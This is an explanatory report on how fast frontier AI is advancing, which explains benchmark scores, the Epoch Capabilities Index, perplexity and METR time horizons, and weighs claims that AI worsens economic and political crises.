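# How fast AI is advancing, and whether its advance is meeting economic and political crises

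## The claim and the terms needed to check it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers broadly to computer systems that turn data into predictions, text, decisions or actions. Most of the public debate concerns the large general-purpose models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models and that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. In late 2026 the commentator Zvi classed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a frontier model in the newsletter *AI #197*.

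A common account of the years since 2022 joins three statements:

- AI capabilities are improving at a rising rate.
- Money and computing power drive that rise.
- The new capabilities, and the spending behind them, worsen economic and political strains that already existed.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, though people tend to assert them together. Progress could be fast and steady and still put many people out of work. Capabilities could accelerate because researchers found better methods, with spending only a minor cause. The spending might even do the most damage if the capabilities disappoint, because lenders and shareholders would then have paid for data centres whose services too few customers want.

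### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

At a press briefing on 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Six days later, in his final address to the General Assembly, he asked governments to prepare for the "responsible pacing of AI" and warned that "our mechanisms for collective action are under growing strain" (Slodkowski, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, 2026).

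His words fall short of the full account in two ways. He worried that AI is developing faster than human understanding of its risks, which could happen even if AI advanced at a constant speed. He also listed AI beside climate change and inequality without arguing that it makes either worse. Rafizadeh, a political scientist writing in Arab News, did make that argument. He wrote that AI may concentrate economic and political power and displace workers in poorer economies, while inequality leaves the poor least able to cope with climate damage. But his figures describe temperatures and the distribution of wealth, and none measures AI's effect on either.

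The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July 2026 that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". Its co-chair Maria Ressa made a weaker claim to reporters, "The pace is not slowing", quoted in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel credits new methods and specialised training data as well as computing power. It is more cautious about the economy, citing both falling employment among young Americans in exposed occupations and Danish data showing effects close to zero. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* similarly concluded from the panel's work that nobody yet knows whether productivity gains will spread to the wider economy.

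Others expect much greater acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) traced much of the recent alarm to a 5 November report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

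If METR is right, the finding also complicates the statement about money and computing power. When a company gets more research done because its own models do part of the work, a count of dollars or chips would miss that driver of progress. But those models also run on chips, so the two explanations overlap.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam rejects the steep version of the trend. He accepts that current systems are impressive, but he uses OpenAI and Google data on work inside those companies to argue that models handle far shorter tasks there than benchmark charts imply. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.) He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict. His evidence has the advantage of coming from real work, but the two companies chose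 what to publish, and he notes that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

Alf Rehn, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, accepts that AI adds to the strain but disputes the usual reason. In ADD's *AI and the Polycrisis* (2026), he argues that optimists and doomers both wrongly imagine one powerful system, when the world has a vast number of fast, skilled and unreliable agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact so that their joint harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms. Rehn's example, taken from the Washington Post, is a run of network outages. AI agents found so many security flaws that organisations rushed out repairs, and the repairs broke things. On this view, strain can increase because more agents are working at speed, even if AI becomes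 no more intelligent.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process that sets them.

Most of the computing has traditionally gone into pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and computer code and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

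Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average (with natural logarithms). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a gauge of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, which is different from how much useful work it can do.

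Prediction alone produces fluent text more easily than true text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that replacing the name in a true statement about one person with another name leaves the sentence grammatical but may make it false. Far more changes of this kind preserve a sentence's fluency than its truth.

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. As a rule of thumb, pretraining a model of standard design takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability as methods improve.

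Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The developer gives the model a task whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or software that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts. The checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of steps found in successful attempts more likely. No human has to write out the solution, which helps because high-quality human data is running short.

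The method works best on tasks whose results are easy to check. Benchmarks also need a scoring rule, so they tend to test the same sort of task that reinforcement learning improves most. Naam calls this a selection bias towards "cut and dry" problems and away from messy work. A model could therefore improve quickly on coding tests but slowly at running a project whose goals change halfway through.

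Models also use computing when they answer questions. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and some systems make several attempts and pick one. An agent works for hours, repeatedly taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. The model's parameters stay the same, but its score can rise with the amount of computing used on each question. Two results for the same model may therefore differ because one tester used more computing, and a chart that mixes results from different amounts of computing can show a gain due as much to the extra computing as to a better model.

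### Speed and acceleration

A quantity grows linearly when it rises by the same amount each year, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each year. Many people call any exponential trend "accelerating" because its curve gets steeper on ordinary graph paper. Under the stricter definition, the one that makes the claim testable, a trend accelerates only when its rate of progress rises. For an exponential trend, this means a shorter doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate.

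If a quantity doubles every d days, then over one year it multiplies by

yearly factor = 2^(365/d)

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The think tank CFG, drawing on METR's research, put the doubling time for software tasks at seven months over six years. A doubling time of 207 days, slightly under seven months, gives 365/207 = 1.76 doublings a year, and 2^1.76 is about 3.4, so the horizon grows about 3.4 times a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 12/3.6 = 3.33 doublings a year, and 2^3.33 is about 10. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so small disagreements about it matter a lot. The UN panel's range of four to seven months implies growth of between 8 and 3.3 times a year, or between 64 and 11 times over two years.

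The table follows an imaginary model that starts with a horizon of one hour.

| Pattern of growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 2.4 more hours each year | 3.4 hours | 5.8 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Steady exponential: doubling every 207 days | 3.4 hours | 11.5 hours | 39 hours |
| Acceleration: doubling every 207 days in the first year, every 3.6 months afterwards | 3.4 hours | 34 hours | 345 hours |

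All three rows agree after one year, so those two points aren't enough to distinguish the patterns. Distinguishing them takes even longer with real data, because each measurement has a wide margin of error.

The formula suits quantities with a true zero, such as hours, dollars and arithmetic operations, but not every score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. One ECI score cannot meaningfully be "twice as high" as another, so analysts compare points gained per year. In the figures that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adapted from Epoch AI, the best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. That would be an acceleration, but only a single step from one steady speed to another, and "faster and faster" needs more than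 one step. Percentage scores stop at 100, so progress on any one benchmark must flatten near the top. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models, and it then cannot show whether they have stopped improving.

### The starting point in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. The economy was already under stress. The pandemic had disrupted supply, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy and food prices. US consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest rise in four decades, and euro-area inflation peaked above 10% that October. Central banks raised interest rates steeply in response. The US Federal Reserve took its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle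 of 2023, which made mortgages, business loans and government debt more expensive. AI caused neither the inflation nor the rate rises, but their after-effects were felt in the same labour markets and elections that AI might later affect. Any estimate of AI's effect on jobs, prices or politics has to separate it from those after-effects.

### Evidence that would count for or against

The case for acceleration would be strong if several measures, built from different tasks, began rising faster at about the same date. The change should still appear when an analyst drops any one model or moves the starting date, and it should show up in completed work as well as in tests. The evidence would be much weaker if the change appeared in only one index, disappeared when testers held the computing budget per question constant, or was absent from companies' records of what their models finish.

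It is harder to establish that money and computing power are the cause, because spending improves models and better models also attract more spending. The fact that spending and capabilities rise together therefore doesn't show that one drives the other. Better evidence would come from models trained by the same method with different amounts of compute, if those trained with more compute reliably scored higher. Shortages could also provide evidence. The UN panel expects shortages of energy and high-quality data to hamper progress. If a developer short of chips or electricity fell behind rivals with similar methods, that would support the causal claim, even if progress slowed. The claim would be weakened if developers with small budgets kept matching the leading models by using their own methods, or if capabilities kept improving at the same rate while compute stayed flat.

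To test whether AI has caused economic or political strain, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. They can compare occupations exposed to AI with similar unexposed ones, or electricity prices near new data centres with prices elsewhere, and look for differences that appeared after the models arrived. If young workers' prospects worsened equally in jobs that AI can hardly affect, higher interest rates would be a likelier explanation. The effects of spending on AI should be considered separately from the effects of its capabilities, because a data centre can raise a town's power bills, or leave a lender with a bad loan, even if its models never replace a worker.

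## Reading benchmark scores and capability indexes

Benchmark scores are harder to compare than exam marks because AI testers often vary the questions, time limit and rules, which exam boards keep the same for every candidate. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know who wrote the tasks, how well people do on them, what software the tester put around the model, and whether the answers could have leaked into its training data.

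People who write a test or publish a score may have an interest in the result. Epoch AI warns that developers may choose to report scores that make their models look good. So when it compiles results, it adds its own test runs and figures from independent leaderboards, which are published regardless of the result.

A benchmark score is easier to interpret when compared with human performance. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, so a model that scores 1% lacks an ability that ordinary people have. A model that scores 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has done better than nearly anyone could.

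The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its task, runs the model's commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The tester also chooses how much the model reasons before answering, and more reasoning doesn't always help. When the testing company Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark, the score rose from 76.7% at the lowest of five settings to 89.8% at the third, then fell to 88.4% at the highest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

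A benchmark score can combine answers from two models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that pass some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge across many academic fields, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions. With Opus 4.8 answering those questions, the score was 53%, a record at the time. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's standing dropped significantly wherever testers counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately.

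Leaks of benchmark questions are harder to detect. If the questions and answers are on the public internet, a developer may collect them along with other training text, and the model can then recall an answer without working it out. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark by training it on similar tasks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so those models may be further behind the leaders than their scores suggest.

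### Scores on four hard benchmarks

In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. The latest figures for ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam come from a list of best scores in Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, as of 22 November 2026. The December 2025 figures are the developers' own, compiled in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). The launch score for FrontierMath Tier 4 comes from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize, which runs that test.

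| Benchmark | Early score | Score on the way | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025, original problems) | 88% (June 2026, corrected problems) | 100% (November 2026, corrected problems) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025) | 54.2% (December 2025) | 96% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 30.2% (July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |
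| Humanity's Last Exam | 22% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025) | 41.0% (December 2025) | 55% (November 2026) |

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 went from almost zero to saturation in under a year and a half. That is fast, but part of the pattern comes from how people build benchmarks. They pick tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes is useless. Scores on new benchmarks therefore tend to start near zero, and a chart that combines several benchmarks will show one steep climb after another even if the underlying progress is steady.

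Developers switch to other tests once models score near the maximum. Epoch AI lists scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test, and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported results on tests that still left room for improvement. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, and 51.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows.

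The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, was already 53% in June 2026 and rose only about two points in the following five months. The remaining questions may be much harder for models. Errors in the answer key would also hold scores down, as would safety filters that block questions on biology or chemistry. The score alone doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

### Faulty tasks, changed tasks and different software

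SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software bugs, using automatic checks to determine whether each repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that reject correct repairs. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

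Those figures imply a set of 500 problems, about 82 of them with faulty checks. A model that repaired every bug correctly but failed all 82 of those checks would score about 84%. The best score on Epoch AI's list is 83%. The benchmark may therefore have saturated well short of 100%, and a model that scores higher might have memorized the accepted answers. In 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. The problems extend beyond coding tests. Zvi noted in November that Epoch AI's new reviews had found severe issues in some common benchmarks.

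Epoch AI has also had to correct its own work. Version 2 of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the 5% score from July 2025 and the 100% score from November 2026 come from different tests. Pages such as Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* give older models' scores on the corrected set, where Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) scored 0% and GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) scored 20%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5, both on the same harness with reasoning at its maximum. These scores show that the improvement is real, but Tier 4 has so few problems that each is worth more than two percentage points, and a gap of that size between two models means little.

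The tests in a composite index can change while its name stays the same. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on it in June 2026, when it combined ten tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. In July the index combined nine tests, and the same model scored 60. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Comparing that score with June's 64.9 would wrongly suggest that AI had not advanced in five months.

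Differences in test software produced the widest gap in scores. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Context is the text a model can see at one time. A long puzzle generates a lot of it, and a model that loses track of what it has already tried will repeat its mistakes.

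OpenAI reports the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and says the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling. That score is closer to what a customer gets from OpenAI's full product. The 62.7% score is better for judging how much the models themselves have improved since March, and by that measure the benchmark is still some way from saturation.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

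Every benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level and almost none elsewhere. Mixing easy and hard questions widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results get noisier.

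The ECI avoids this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale; Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41. It uses a method from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, and a new model takes only the hard test and scores 70%. The old model's scores show how much harder the second test is. The new model's score then places it above the old one, even though it never took the easy test.

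Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best fit all the observed scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a model doesn't get a higher ECI just for being newer or larger.

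An ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and 4.6 × 0.21 is about 0.97, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)), or about 72%. A model ten points lower, at 140, should score about 25%. The same ten-point difference between 160 and 170 should raise the score only from about 95% to about 99%, because the benchmark has almost no room left for improvement. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, going from 160 to 170 would still raise the expected score from about 76% to about 88%.

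Each additional ECI point therefore adds a varying number of percentage points to a benchmark score, but on a given benchmark it multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The odds are the expected share of successes divided by the expected share of failures. Ten more points multiply them by about eight on the steeper benchmark and by a little over two on WeirdML.

The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI. In theory, ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the formula, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says its authors chose the simplest statistical framework they could. A point also doesn't correspond to a set amount of useful work. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, but the method doesn't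 guarantee that this relation will last.

The index also shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Benchmark tuning can inflate a model's ECI, and a specialist model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so the strongest models could become impossible to place if models improve faster than people can write harder tests. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers worked on it, though Epoch AI runs the index independently.

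### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

The table lists selected record-holders. The first six rows come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, and the last two from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
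| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

The record score rose by less than four points in the 15 months after GPT-4, then by almost 13 in the six months ending with o1, one of the first reasoning models. Records are also being broken sooner. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has held it for even a third as long.

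Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by five points after less than ten weeks. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable and place it above the trend for reasoning models, but stress that it is a single data point. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 17 November, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that it scored slightly below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

Small gaps between scores deserve little weight. In June, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record score by 0.8 points, but the two models' 90% ranges overlap almost completely. Scores also change after publication, because each new result changes the fit for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the September table and 152 in a later one, although Anthropic had not changed the model. By 22 November, the best score on Epoch AI's list was 173.

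In November Epoch AI switched to Bayesian statistics, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. There is a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are more informative than a ranking, which would only show Astra ahead of both.

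### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Benchmarks test finished models. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking the base model, which is the model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning and other later steps. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and urged other developers to publish theirs.

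OpenAI reports log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity, for which lower is better. The typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token is e^(−log-perplexity).

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
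| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The text is therefore less exposed to leaks and more stable than most benchmarks, but outsiders can't check the figures without OpenAI's permission. Microsoft had permission and uses the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so its score is directly comparable with OpenAI's.

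Perplexity scores are harder to compare when developers use different tokenizers. If one tokenizer cuts a file into fewer, longer pieces than another, each piece is harder to predict, so perplexity rises even when the model predicts the whole file equally well. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the file's length in bytes and removes most of that difference.

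In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Yet the ECI rose from 126 to 153 while perplexity was flat. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning. OpenAI concedes that reasoning raises capabilities drastically without lowering perplexity. Anyone tracking only perplexity over those three years would have missed most of the advance.

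The flat stretch may also hide some real improvement, because OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. If the newer tokenizer splits text into longer pieces, the change would have made the improvement look smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. OpenAI attributes the 2026 improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

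Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge as perplexity falls. He reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a base model that scored about 0.76. Zvi accepts this account but questions whether lower perplexity was the cause, since training methods, compute and much else were improving at the same time. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Google DeepMind researchers say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate.

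OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. A further difficulty with any such limit is that some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so perplexity can't fall below an unknown floor. Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly as models approach this floor, with each small gain bringing a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening curve alone would not show whether progress is slowing or models are nearing the floor.

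## Measuring AI by the length of task it completes

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in hours of human work, such as a programmer's. That unit has an obvious meaning outside AI research, unlike a point on the ECI or a slightly lower perplexity. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The two-hour figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task. Debugging a complicated system for a day is a long task, because each repair uncovers new problems that make sense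 only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began by collecting 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take one minute to 30 hours. The last seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

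The researchers then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks, collecting over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

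Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a sliding score, the pass mark was a typical human result. The last step was to fit a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, so the probability of success is 50% when t equals h. But Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

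A computer program finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 variants of one problem don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The horizon at any other success rate p is then

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The time a task takes a person predicts well, but far from perfectly, whether a model will complete it. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding "half the time" therefore means partly that the model can do some tasks and not others, and partly that its results on the same task vary by chance.

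### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. At p = 80%, the formula gives 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585

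Each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. Doubling the length adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm, so with a slope of 0.585, the log-odds of success fall by 0.585 × 0.693, or about 0.41. This multiplies the odds by e^(−0.41), which is about two-thirds.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
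| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is very shallow. The model is expected to fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, yet finish about a quarter of those that take 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5 the gap was more than tenfold, so the model looked like a large advance by its 50% horizon even though its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

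### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and remeasured 14 models. The table gives selected 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. These figures predate a correction METR made in March 2026.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
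| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Both columns cover the same models, but the change of tasks lowered the early models' time horizons and raised those of recent models. That change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The estimate also depends on which years an analyst includes.

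Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts to find out what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1, released a year later, did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, its most common fault. Long tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes, so a model that can recover from them gets further.

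METR (2026) found that its curve-fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. The correction removed this penalty and lowered recent values by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The table's values for recent models would also be somewhat lower today.

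On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement the result caused online despite METR's warning about noise. METR does not measure every leading model, and its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those with no published horizon.

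### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) described even this suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could set an upper limit. METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the result was. Lee concludes that the chart's apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

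The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest will include many that are actually shorter, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too high. METR's rough correction would lower them by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

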